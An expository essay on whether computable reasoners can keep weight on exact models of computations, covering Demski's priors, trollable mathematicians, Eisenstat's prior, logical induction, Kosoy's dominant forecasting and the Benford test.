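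A theorem that Lenore and Manuel Blum proved in 1975 limits how much more we could cover by choosing models in some cleverer way than by their running time. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot calls a class of sequences effectively countable if a single program can generate a list that includes all of them. According to the theorem, a class is effectively countable exactly when, in a certain technical sense, a common limit on running time covers all its members.

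The sequences to which a computable reasoner gives positive weight form such a class. To make the list, start from each possible opening string and keep adding the output the reasoner considers likelier, or either output if the two are about equally likely. If a sequence has positive weight, the reasoner's total loss on it is finite, so the probability it gives to the correct next output approaches 1. From some point on, the likelier output is always the correct one, so the sequence appears on the list.

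Belot also finds that a computable Bayesian can match any computable learner at guessing the next output, but doing so generally keeps its confidence in those guesses from approaching 1, even when they are always right. A reasoner that gives the right output a probability of 0.51 every time has a log loss of almost one bit per output. The probability it gives the whole sequence therefore tends to zero, which means it gives the exact model no weight even though it always guesses correctly.

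### From outputs to sentences

So far the reasoner has only predicted outputs. It may also assign probabilities to general claims, such as "m(n) = f(n) for all n". When both programs always halt, this is a Π1 sentence, so a single counterexample would refute it.

"This program halts on every input" is more complicated, because it means that for every input there is some number of steps after which the program halts. Logicians call a sentence of this form Π2. No single observation refutes it, because a program that is still running after a billion steps may halt at the next one. No finite set of observations proves it either. If we don't know whether f always halts, the claim that m models f exactly and always produces an output also depends on a Π2 sentence about f.

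Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask how close an algorithm can come to a coherent probability function over such sentences. They first consider a condition that Gaifman introduced in 1964, which seems a natural way to learn a general claim from its instances. It requires the probability of "every number has this property" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all numbers up to n have it. A coherent function already gives probability 1 to every instance of a true Π1 sentence, so under Gaifman's condition it must give the sentence probability 1 as well. Applying the condition to increasingly complex sentences shows that the function must give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no algorithm can compute this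 function, even in the limit.

Without Gaifman's condition, some coherent functions are limit-computable, and Mercier and colleagues prove that none can be more computable than that. The argument is simplest for a fully computable function. An algorithm that could compute the probabilities could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting either each sentence or its negation while keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. It would then have a consistent answer to every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

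They find limit-computable probabilities little consolation, because a reasoner cannot know at any finite stage whether its current estimate is nearly right, or even whether it is too high or too low.

### Drawing sentences at random

Demski's 2012 algorithm approaches a coherent function of this kind. The function is defined by a process that draws sentences at random, from a distribution that gives every sentence some chance. The process keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and with the sentences already kept, and discards the others. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. Any sentence consistent with the axioms may be drawn first, so its probability is above zero. Checking consistency requires a solution to the halting problem, but an algorithm can approximate the results.

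*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes a version of the prior that draws programs instead of sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process keeps or rejects the whole list. A short program can therefore assert every output of a computation at once. In the approximation, a proof checker searches each list for contradictions for a limited time, and that limit grows so fast that at the fifth stage it has almost 20,000 digits.

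According to *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*, this modified prior dominates Solomonoff's universal prior if the language includes a symbol for the observed bits. The proof uses one program that the process may draw, which runs Solomonoff's universal machine on random bits and asserts that the observations will match the output. All its assertions are consistent with arithmetic, so the modified prior gives every bit string at least a fixed fraction of its universal probability. An exact model of an observed sequence therefore keeps constant weight, though again only for an ideal reasoner.

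The same post conjectures that natural computable approximations would predict computations badly, even with enough time to compute all the earlier outputs. The process favours programs that assert nothing about the difficult cases, because a program that asserts very little runs little risk of contradiction.

### The price of becoming certain of every true Π1 sentence

A reasoner that has seen a Π1 sentence hold in case after case might reasonably become more confident of it. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises an unwelcome consequence that Will Sawin and Demski proved at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. If a computable sequence of probability assignments converges to probability 1 on every true Π1 sentence, and has some plausible coherence properties, then it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

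We can see why with another kind of contrary program, R. Let S be the sentence "R halts on every input". A program can refer to its own code, so R can calculate the reasoner's probability for S. On input k, R checks this probability at stages k, k+1, k+2 and so on, and halts at the first stage where it is below 1/1000.

If R never halted on some input k, the reasoner's probability for S would stay at 1/1000 or more from stage k onwards. But "R never halts on input k" would then be a true Π1 sentence, so its probability would converge to 1. Because that sentence contradicts S, the probability of S would converge to 0. Both can't happen, so R halts on every input.

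This makes S true, and it means that the probability of S is below 1/1000 at infinitely many stages. If the probability converges, its limit is at most 1/1000. The same argument works with one in a billion in place of 1/1000. S is short because R needs little more code than the reasoner.

A reasoner that becomes certain of every true claim that two always-halting programs agree exactly will therefore come close to rejecting some true claims that a program always halts. This is a reason not to demand certainty in the limit, but it doesn't rule out constant probability. Demski's 2012 prior gives every true Π1 and Π2 sentence a positive limiting probability. The theorem doesn't apply to this prior because the limiting probability of some true Π1 sentences is below 1.

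### Misleading a Bayesian with true proofs

A computable reasoner can't be coherent, but it can respect propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", because truth tables are enough to check that. It can then update by Bayes' rule each time someone proves a theorem. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2018) shows that a "troll" who reveals only true theorems can still move such a reasoner's probability for an undecided sentence up and down as often as they like, by choosing which theorems to reveal.

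The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. Let x be the undecided sentence. The troll looks for a theorem t to which the reasoner assigns a probability of at most 1/2 given x. Such a theorem always exists, because otherwise the reasoner's probabilities would separate all the theorems of arithmetic from all the sentences that arithmetic refutes, and no algorithm can do this.

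The troll then reveals "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is one. It rules out the case in which x is true and t is false, and leaves every case in which x is false. Suppose the reasoner starts with x at 1/2 and gives t a probability of 1/2 if x is true. The theorem then rules out a case with probability 1/4. In 1/4 of the remaining 3/4, x is true, so the probability of x falls to 1/3. With another theorem of the same kind it falls to 1/5, then to 1/9, and after ten theorems to less than one in a thousand. To push it back up, the troll reveals theorems of the form "not x implies t".

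Real mathematicians sometimes react in a similar way. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, by which one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this absurd may reasonably doubt the axiom. But the troll can always find more such consequences, whether x is true or false.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute x, the swings can continue forever and come as close to 0 and to 1 as the troll likes. If a proof or refutation exists, the reasoner can still be badly wrong until it appears. This can happen even with an exact model, because theorems unrelated to the outputs can lower its probability although the outputs never contradict it.

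Demski is less concerned about an actual troll than about reasoners misleading themselves, since any theorem prover has to look for proofs in some order, and that order could be a bad one. His follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, makes the worry more serious. It shows that a troll can drive the probability of an undecidable x towards zero by going through all the theorems y of arithmetic and revealing "x implies y" for each one, without searching for theorems that the reasoner finds improbable. This works even if the reasoner has much more computing power than the troll and can predict what it will reveal. To keep the probability of x above a fixed positive number, the reasoner would have to give positive probability to x together with all the theorems, and no computable prior can do that.

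### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's way of avoiding this problem. The reasoner updates on the fact that a sentence came next in the sequence of things it was told, not only on the fact that the sentence is true.

The construction begins with a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance. The reasoner imagines someone drawing sentences from μ one at a time, and redrawing whenever a sentence contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. This is Demski's 2012 process with a weaker consistency test that an algorithm can carry out. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the sequence. When the reasoner sees its first theorem, it updates as if that theorem was the first sentence drawn, and it treats later theorems the same way.

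Whatever the reasoner has seen so far, the next sentence drawn may be S, as long as S doesn't contradict what came before. The chance of this is at least μ(S), because redrawing only makes the remaining sentences more likely. This gives a lower bound of μ(S) on the probability of S. By the same argument for "not S", the probability of S is at most 1 − μ(not S) until something rules out "not S". If μ(S) is 2^-20, no selection of theorems can lower the probability of S below about one in a million unless the theorems refute S.

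In the troll's earlier strategy, each new implication removed half the remaining probability of x. Here, the truth of x depends on future sentences, which the reasoner always expects to come from the same distribution. Past theorems affect the probability of x only through the combinations they rule out.

The probabilities also converge. If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of arithmetic, the limit is a coherent function that doesn't depend on the order of the theorems. The probabilities converge because we can choose a large finite set of sentences that the theorems will never settle, such that the imagined sequence very probably reaches x or "not x" before any unsettled sentence outside the set. After some time, the reasoner has seen all the logical relations within the set, so a later theorem that connects x with something outside it has hardly any effect.

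But the prior can give only a few sentences much protection. The chances in μ add up to no more than 1, so at most 99 sentences can have a lower bound above 0.01, and the guaranteed range for all the rest is wider. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result, objects that a troll can therefore still cause large swings in the probability of nearly every sentence. The commenter finds this especially unnatural for infinite families of similar sentences, where only a few members can be well protected.

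The reasoner also never learns how its informant selects theorems. After a thousand theorems that all count against x, it still expects the next sentence to come from μ. Another commenter calls this way of avoiding the troll "a bit cheaty". The reasoner may also give substantial probability to sentences that can be disproved in arithmetic, until someone reveals the relevant theorems, because it checks only for propositional contradictions.

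This last weakness explains how Eisenstat's prior can be consistent with Putnam's argument. The prior is computable, and it keeps a positive lower bound on the probability of the sentence "m(n) = f(n) for all n" even when f is the reasoner's own contrary program. But propositional logic treats that sentence as a single unit, so it doesn't connect the sentence with the individual outputs. The reasoner can believe the general claim to some constant degree without the belief improving any of its predictions.

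### The three test computations

Putnam's argument doesn't prevent a reasoner from giving constant weight to "always 1" as a model of the Goldbach checker, because the rule takes almost no computation to run. It is harder to ensure a high probability for Goldbach's conjecture as a sentence. If arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, then it is true, because a counterexample would refute it. Even so, the probability assigned by a Bayesian who updates on theorems could swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. With Eisenstat's prior, the probability would converge and stay above a fixed positive number, but it would never approach 1.

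The digits of π do not contradict these theorems either. Some programs print the first n digits in fewer than n^3 steps for large n, so the reasoner that spends about n^4 steps keeps constant weight on one of them, though it still cannot compute the 10^100th digit in practice.

The contrary program has an exact model that the reasoner can't give any weight in its predictions. The reasoner can still give constant probability to the claim that the model is exact, but its total log loss will be at least one bit per output.

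## Logical induction: constant probability in the limit

Putnam's argument rules out a computable reasoner that keeps predictive weight on an exact model of every computation, but it allows one whose probabilities may be badly wrong for a while and eventually settle at sensible values. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI constructed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). Its probability for any sentence that the axioms can't refute converges to a number above zero, and it learns to predict many features of long computations before it has time to run them.

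The idea comes from de Finetti's betting game. An opponent who knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't know can win money from it for certain, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the game but require only that no fast program can win unlimited amounts from the reasoner while risking a limited amount.

### Theorems, prices and traders

The reasoner works in stages, called days, and may do more computation each day than the day before. A program called the deductive process outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

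Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 0.75. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its own prices.

The opponents are programs called traders. On day n, a trader has time polynomial in n to list sentences and write a formula for each that gives the number of shares to buy or sell. The formula can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. One simple trader compares the prices of a sentence A and "not not A", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

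The formulas have to be continuous, which means that a very small change in a price can only cause a small change in a trade. This is necessary because some sentences are about their own prices. An example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", which one can write in arithmetic using Gödel's method. Traders should buy this sentence if its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise, because it is then false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. A trader with a continuous formula that buys at low prices and sells at high ones does neither at some price in between.

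### When a trader exploits the prices

On any given day, many sentences are unsettled, and some will never be settled, so the value of a trader's shares depends on which of those sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every world that is still possible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to each sentence consistently with propositional logic, and it is still possible if every theorem published so far is true in it.

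A trader exploits the prices if the value of its cash and shares has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all worlds still possible on those days. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the prices.

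A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process has published "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every possible world, so the trader has gained at least $5.

The logical induction criterion only restricts what happens in the long run. It lets traders win limited amounts, so a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices are set to zero on the 23rd day.

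### How to compute the prices

It isn't obvious that an algorithm can find such prices, because there are infinitely many traders and their trades depend on the prices it sets. Garrabrant and colleagues first show how to set prices against a single trader and then combine all the traders into one.

Given any prices for the sentences in the trader's list, we can raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous because the trader's formulas are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it can't make a profit.

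The algorithm may not be able to find these prices exactly, but it can go through all possible lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2^-n dollars on day n in every world. The trader's gains over all days then add up to less than $1.

The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and treats each pair as a trader. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. Each trader has one copy for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the algorithm scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget. It then adds up the trades of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^-(k+b). This infinite sum reduces to a finite calculation because trader k only joins on day k, and on any given day all sufficiently large budgets have the same effect.

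The algorithm then sets each day's prices against this weighted sum, which gains less than $1 in total. The other copies can't lose more than $2 between them after weighting, so the weighted gain of any one copy is less than $3. Without the weighting, trader k with a budget of b dollars gains less than

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

Since this is finite for every trader, no trader exploits the prices.

The weights play much the same role as a Bayesian's prior. Someone who bets on an exact model against a Bayesian mixture can multiply their money by at most 1/w, where w is the model's prior weight. In logical induction, the most a trader can win is also roughly inversely proportional to its weight.

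### Why an unrefuted sentence keeps a positive price

Suppose the price of some sentence keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader can buy a share whenever the price is below 40 cents and sell it when the price is above 60, for a profit of at least 20 cents each time. It must never hold more than one share, because a trader that risks unlimited losses doesn't count as exploiting the prices. If the swings never end, this trader's profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so its price for every sentence must converge.

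A logical inductor can be constructed for any computable order of theorems, and its prices converge. Demski's trolls, who choose which theorems to reveal, therefore can't keep a price oscillating forever.

Similar traders make the limiting prices coherent. If the price of a theorem stayed below 95 cents, a trader could wait for the deductive process to output it, then buy a share every day and make more than five cents on each. Demski's 2012 algorithm is also coherent in the limit, so a logical inductor's advantage is mainly in what it learns before the limit.

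The result most relevant to exact models is what Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. The limiting probability of a sentence S is above 0 unless the axioms refute S, and below 1 unless they prove S.

To see why, suppose the axioms don't refute S but its price tends to zero. A trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1. After a hundred purchases, it has a hundred shares, and there is still a possible world in which S is true and they are worth $100. The number of shares grows without limit, so the trader exploits the prices. To keep its formula continuous, the actual trader buys each share gradually as the price falls. If S is unprovable, another trader, which sells S as its price approaches $1, keeps the limit below 1.

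A further theorem, the Occam bound, gives a minimum size for the limit. Write P∞(S) for the limiting price of S, and κ(S) for roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints S. If the axioms do not refute S, then

P∞(S) ≥ C × 2^-κ(S),

where C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. If the axioms don't prove S, the limit is at most 1 − C × 2^-κ(S). The constant depends on the logical inductor and on the choice of universal machine, so for a particular sentence the theorem alone gives no number.

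### From one sentence to infinitely many

Many theories, including the usual set theory, have infinitely many axioms. If a reasoner gave each axiom a probability of 1/2 and treated them as independent, the probability that the first n were all true would be 2^-n, which tends to zero.

A logical inductor avoids this through a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call uniform non-dogmatism. If a program can generate a list of sentences and the list is consistent with the axioms, there is a number ε > 0 such that, for every n, the limiting probability that the first n sentences are all true is at least ε.

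The theorem also applies to observations about which the axioms imply nothing. We can add symbols b1, b2, b3, ... to the language, each standing for one bit from an unknown source. If a program m predicts every bit, its predictions form a list of the required kind. The limiting probability that the first n bits match m's predictions therefore stays above a fixed positive number for every n, as it would for a Bayesian who gave m a positive prior probability.

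The limiting prices in fact dominate the universal mixture. If M(x) is the probability that Levin's version of Solomonoff's mixture gives to a string x, there is a positive constant C such that

P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x)

for every x. The converse fails, because the limiting prices also give positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, and the universal mixture doesn't. In a shorter account, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a logical inductor as a computable approximation to a distribution that dominates every mixture of Levin's kind.

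The reasoner can learn from such data by conditioning. It sets the price of A given B to the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the new prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B. A positive limiting price is useful because conditioning on a sentence is difficult if its probability tends to zero.

### The claim that a model is exact

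Let H be the claim that m(n) = f(n) for all n, where m and f are programs that always halt. Suppose the axioms prove only true statements of arithmetic. There are three cases.

- If H is provable, its price tends to 1.
- If H is true but unprovable, its price tends to a number above 0 and below 1.
- If H is false, a single disagreement refutes it, so its price tends to 0.

If H is true, its price therefore always has a positive limit. From some day on, the price stays above half that limit, so the reasoner gives the model at least a constant positive probability. Before that day, the price can be anything, including zero. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, the price is exactly zero on any day when no active trader mentions H.

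Eisenstat's prior gives a lower bound from the first day, but it doesn't connect the general claim with the individual outputs. A logical inductor also learns about the individual outputs. For any list of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof to appear, collect the profit and start again.

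If H is true, the sentences "m(1) = f(1)", "m(2) = f(2)" and so on form such a list. They take little time to write down even if f takes centuries to run. The reasoner becomes almost certain of the nth agreement by day n at the latest, possibly long before anyone can check it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

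The probability the reasoner gives H needn't tend to 1, even though the probability of each instance does. For example, given any computable function g, however fast it grows, the reasoner becomes almost certain by day n that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with g(n) or fewer symbols. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the probability that it has no such proof of any length tends to a limit below 1. The axioms can't exclude "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number, and no finite calculation can rule out that the general claim fails for one of those.

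Because a logical inductor doesn't become certain of the unprovable Π1 sentences, Sawin and Demski's theorem doesn't apply to it, and its probability for every true Π2 sentence can also have a positive limit.

But non-dogmatism offers only weak support for H. It gives a positive limiting price to every sentence that the axioms can't refute. If H is true but unprovable, that includes "not H", the false claim that the model fails somewhere. The theorem doesn't require the price of H to be higher than the price of "not H", however many outputs have matched.

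### Why this doesn't contradict Putnam

The limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's mixture, so they give positive probability to an exact model of every computable sequence of data. Putnam's argument doesn't apply to them because no algorithm can compute them. The daily prices are computable, so they do have a contrary program.

Call that program g. The sentence "g(n) = 1" is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

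Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of this sentence on day n tends to 50 cents. If it were noticeably below 50 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy shares on those days, and all of them would be worth $1. If it were noticeably above 50 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. The price must therefore get so close to 50 cents that no trader can profit from the difference. The same happens with any other threshold. For example, if the sentence is true when its price is below 80 cents, the price tends to 80 cents.

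They give a human version of the puzzle. A friend with a scanner that reads your exact beliefs asks how probable you think this claim is: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability will be above 80%, which makes the claim false, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability will be below 80%, which makes it true. The stable response is to stay so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will find you on.

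The reasoner becomes certain of the rule that determines g's outputs, even while its prices for those outputs stay near one half. "g agrees with g on every input" is a theorem, so its price tends to 1. The day-n price of "g(n) = 1 exactly when the day-n price of 'g(n) = 1' is below 50 cents" also tends to 1. But the reasoner can't use this rule to predict g(n), because it must set the day-n price of "g(n) = 1" before it can apply the rule. That price goes to 0 or 1 only on later days, after the deductive process has published the nth output.

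### No computable date for the guarantee

The most serious weakness of a guarantee in the limit is that it may take effect too late to be useful. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. For any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a date after which the inductor's probability for that sentence stays within a given distance of 1.

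Suppose such a program existed. We could then decide whether any sentence S is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof of S and one for a missed deadline. A deadline is missed if the price of S is still more than some distance from 1 after the date calculated for that distance. If S is provable, no deadline is ever missed, so only the proof search succeeds. If S is unprovable, its limiting price is below 1, so we eventually find a missed deadline. But no algorithm can decide provability in general, so no such program exists.

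The same argument applies to refutable sentences and prices near 0. If H is false, no general method can calculate when its price will have fallen below, say, 10%. The reasoner may still give H a price of 90% on day one billion, even though the model fails on some enormous input.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it searches through lists of fractions and checks them against every relevant combination of true and false sentences, and the number of combinations can double with each additional sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Giving the traders less time speeds up the algorithm, but it then learns fewer patterns. The algorithm does not choose which sentences are worth thinking about either. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in the shorter account that the way it updates its beliefs is not very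 transparent.

### Kosoy's reservations and dominant forecasting

One critic sharpened the complaint about timing by imagining a version of the algorithm that stops adding traders after some astronomically large number. The proofs about the limit would no longer work, but nobody would see a different price in their lifetime. The critic concluded that these proofs can't be what would make the algorithm good in practice. Similarly, trying every fraction in an arbitrary order eventually comes as close as one likes to the point where a curve crosses zero, but it is a much worse method than Newton's, which uses the slope of the curve.

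Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on learning theory, agreed that the criterion is too weak on its own. She was more interested in forecasting than in formal logic, and developed a more general version of the theory, which she calls dominant forecasting. In this version, a forecaster predicts a sequence of observations of any kind, not just theorems, and gamblers bet against the forecaster. No gambler on a given list can win unlimited amounts with limited losses.

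Kosoy argued, however, that no method can learn every pattern within a fixed time. If two models agree on the first billion outputs, nobody can tell them apart from those outputs alone. A Bayesian has the same difficulty. If we keep only the first N traders, we are still protected against each of them.

She also pointed out that the construction gives a stronger guarantee than the criterion requires. In dominant forecasting, each gambler's winnings have an explicit limit that depends on its weight and how much it risks. She compared this to a limit on the number of mistakes, since it doesn't show when the mistakes occur.

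Trader 20 with a budget of $1 can gain at most 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million, against a logical inductor. Suppose this trader can run an exact model quickly enough to know each output in advance, and that each output is published before the next bet. Whenever the price of the correct output is 50 cents or less, the trader bets all its money on that output and at least doubles it. It would exceed the limit after 23 doublings, so the price can be 50 cents or less at most 22 times after the trader joins. The exact numbers are slightly different because the trader's formula has to be continuous. A Bayesian who gives an exact model a weight of 2^-20 can assign the correct output a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times.

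The algorithm thus gives nearly the same protection as Bayesian updating for quick models whose traders come early in the list. For a trader a thousand places down, the limit on winnings is more than 10^301 dollars, though that is only about a thousand doublings. The order of the list therefore matters a great deal. Kosoy suggested weighting traders by the length of their programs, as Solomonoff did with models, but she didn't know whether different universal machines would give similar prices.

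The critic is right that convergence alone gives no reason to trust the price on any particular day. The bound on traders' winnings gives some reason, but only to someone who knows which traders come early and what patterns they can detect.

### Why the limiting prices fail the criterion

A later result by a writer known as Diffractor shows that some trader can exploit a logical inductor's limiting prices if a reasoner uses them from the first day and never changes them. Used this way, the limiting prices fail the criterion, even if the inductor's prices improve over time.

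We can see roughly why by considering ten new symbols about which the axioms imply nothing. There are 1,024 ways for them to be true or false, so at least one combination has a limiting price of at most 1/1,024. A trader can buy 32 shares in it for about three cents. The axioms never refute the combination, so there is always a possible world in which the shares are worth $32. With twenty symbols, the trader can buy 1,024 shares for about a tenth of a cent. It can continue with more symbols while spending less than $1 in total, and there is no upper limit on what the shares may be worth. This example assumes fixed prices, but in an actual logical inductor, prices rise when a trader tries to buy too many cheap shares.

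This seems to count against the criterion as an account of good reasoning, because the probabilities that logical inductors approach fail it. Demski found the result puzzling but "far from damning". Logical inductors do eventually trust their future prices more than their present ones, as one would expect if thinking improves their beliefs.

He also described a weak version of the criterion, which fixed prices can satisfy. In unpublished work, which he credited mostly to Eisenstat, the difference between the two versions turned out to be small. As Demski remembered the theorem, any method that satisfies the weak criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original criterion for every deductive process.

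Demski thought this universal requirement was the important one, and that the 2016 paper should have emphasised it. A designer who knows in advance which theorems will appear can choose suitable prices for that list alone, so the reasoner need not have learned anything. A method that works for every list has to learn from the theorems as they appear. If Demski's recollection is correct, the failure of the fixed prices is a problem for how the criterion is stated, but makes little difference to which general methods count as logical inductors.

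### Goldbach, π and the contrary program

If Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, the probability the reasoner assigns to it tends to 1. If the conjecture is true but unprovable, the probability tends to some number between 0 and 1. In both cases, for large n, the reasoner is almost certain by day n that the Goldbach checker outputs 1 on its nth input. If the conjecture is false, the probability tends to 0, but nobody can calculate in general how long this will take.

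If the axioms prove that two correct programs for π print the same digits, the price of that claim tends to one dollar. Another theorem about logical inductors covers the remote digits. It applies to a sequence of positions that grows so fast that no polynomial-time program can calculate the digits there. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. If one-tenth of these digits are 7s, and no trader can use the prices to pick out an infinite group of positions where 7s are more or less common than that, then the price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" on day n tends to ten cents.

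The digits of π seem likely to satisfy this condition, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also concerns the whole sequence, so it doesn't guarantee a sensible price for any single digit, such as the 10^100th. If the deductive process eventually publishes that digit, the price of the correct value will go to $1, but until then the criterion allows any price.

The reasoner's probability that the contrary program's code is an exact model of that program tends to 1, but its probability for each output, on the day it has to predict that output, tends to one half.

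## The bounded-computation case: an exact model can exist and still be unusable

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks like coin flips. Suppose the generator's code is public but its 128-bit seed is secret. Each of the 2^128 possible seeds gives a candidate model of the outputs, which is the program that runs the generator on that seed. The model with the right seed is exact. A reasoner has no reason to prefer any seed, so it gives each model a prior weight of 2^-128.

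A Bayesian with unlimited computing power soon identifies the seed. Each output bit rules out about half of the wrong seeds that remain. After 128 bits, about one wrong seed is left on average, and after 140 bits the chance that any is left is about one in 4,000. From then on, the Bayesian predicts the outputs almost perfectly. Its total log loss can't exceed 128 bits, because the posterior weight of an exact model never falls below its prior weight.

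No ordinary reasoner can do this calculation, because trying every seed would take about 10^19 years at a trillion seeds per second. Cryptographers assume that no method is much faster, or more precisely, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no fast algorithm can reverse except on a tiny fraction of inputs. From any one-way function one can build a generator whose next bit no polynomial-time algorithm can guess with probability noticeably above one half. A reasoner limited to such algorithms does best to keep predicting one half. After a million outputs its total loss is a million bits, compared with the Bayesian's 128.

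The assumption is unproved, and strictly it concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so the choice of 128 bits is a practical judgement about computing power. It also concerns the average over seeds. For any particular seed, a fast program with that seed written into its code predicts every bit, but that program is hard to find.

Before any outputs arrive, the reasoner has ordinary uncertainty about the secret seed. After 140 bits, the outputs almost certainly determine the seed, and the remaining uncertainty is logical. The reasoner could run the right model in an instant if it knew which one it was, whereas with π it has an exact model but can't run it as far as the remote digits. Putting weight on a model improves predictions only if the reasoner can both find the model and run it in time.

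Guarantees in the limit don't remove this difficulty. The reasoner that covers every program able to print its first n outputs within n^3 steps starts running the ith program on its list only after i outputs have arrived. With 2^128 seeds to list, the right one has at least an even chance of coming after place 2^127, so the reasoner would probably have to wait for more than 10^38 outputs before running the right program.

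### The Benford test

If a reasoner can't use an exact model, it can still notice how often similar claims have been true. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed a test of this ability, based on Benford's law, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. Under Benford's law, which holds for many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with a frequency of log10(1 + 1/d), or about 30.1% for the digit 1. Powers of 3 provably follow the law.

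The test uses powers of 3 that are far too large to compute. In arrow notation, 3↑^1 k is the ordinary power 3^k. Each extra arrow stands for repeating the operation that has one arrow fewer. To find 3↑^2 k, for example, we start with 3 and raise 3 to the power of the latest result, k − 1 times in all. To find 3↑^3 k, we do the same with the two-arrow operation in place of the ordinary power.

With one arrow, 3↑^1 3 is 27. With two, 3↑^2 3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑^3 3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

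A program passes the Benford test if, as n grows, the probability it gives to "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1" tends to log10(2). The program's time limit may be enormous, but it doesn't grow fast enough for the program to compute the numbers. Nobody has proved that the first digits of this sequence follow Benford's law, but any sequence that does follow it and grows fast enough would work as well.

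One could pass by writing 0.301 into the code, so the more interesting task is to learn the right probability for every sequence of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues define the general case with the idea of an irreducible pattern. Take an infinite set of sentences that a fast program can recognise, each of which the standard axioms of set theory either prove or refute. Let W be any fast program that selects some of these sentences, let K(W) be its length in bits, and let r be the fraction of true sentences among the first m that it selects. The set is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 upwards,

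|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

No fast program can pick out a group of these sentences that are true noticeably more or less often than the rest. The allowed deviation shrinks with m at the rate that probability theory gives for coin flips. With c = 1 and a 10-bit program, for example, r can differ from p by at most about 1.6 percentage points after a million sentences. The allowed deviation is larger for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will pick out an unusual group by luck. If independent flips of a biased coin decided which sentences were true, the set would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

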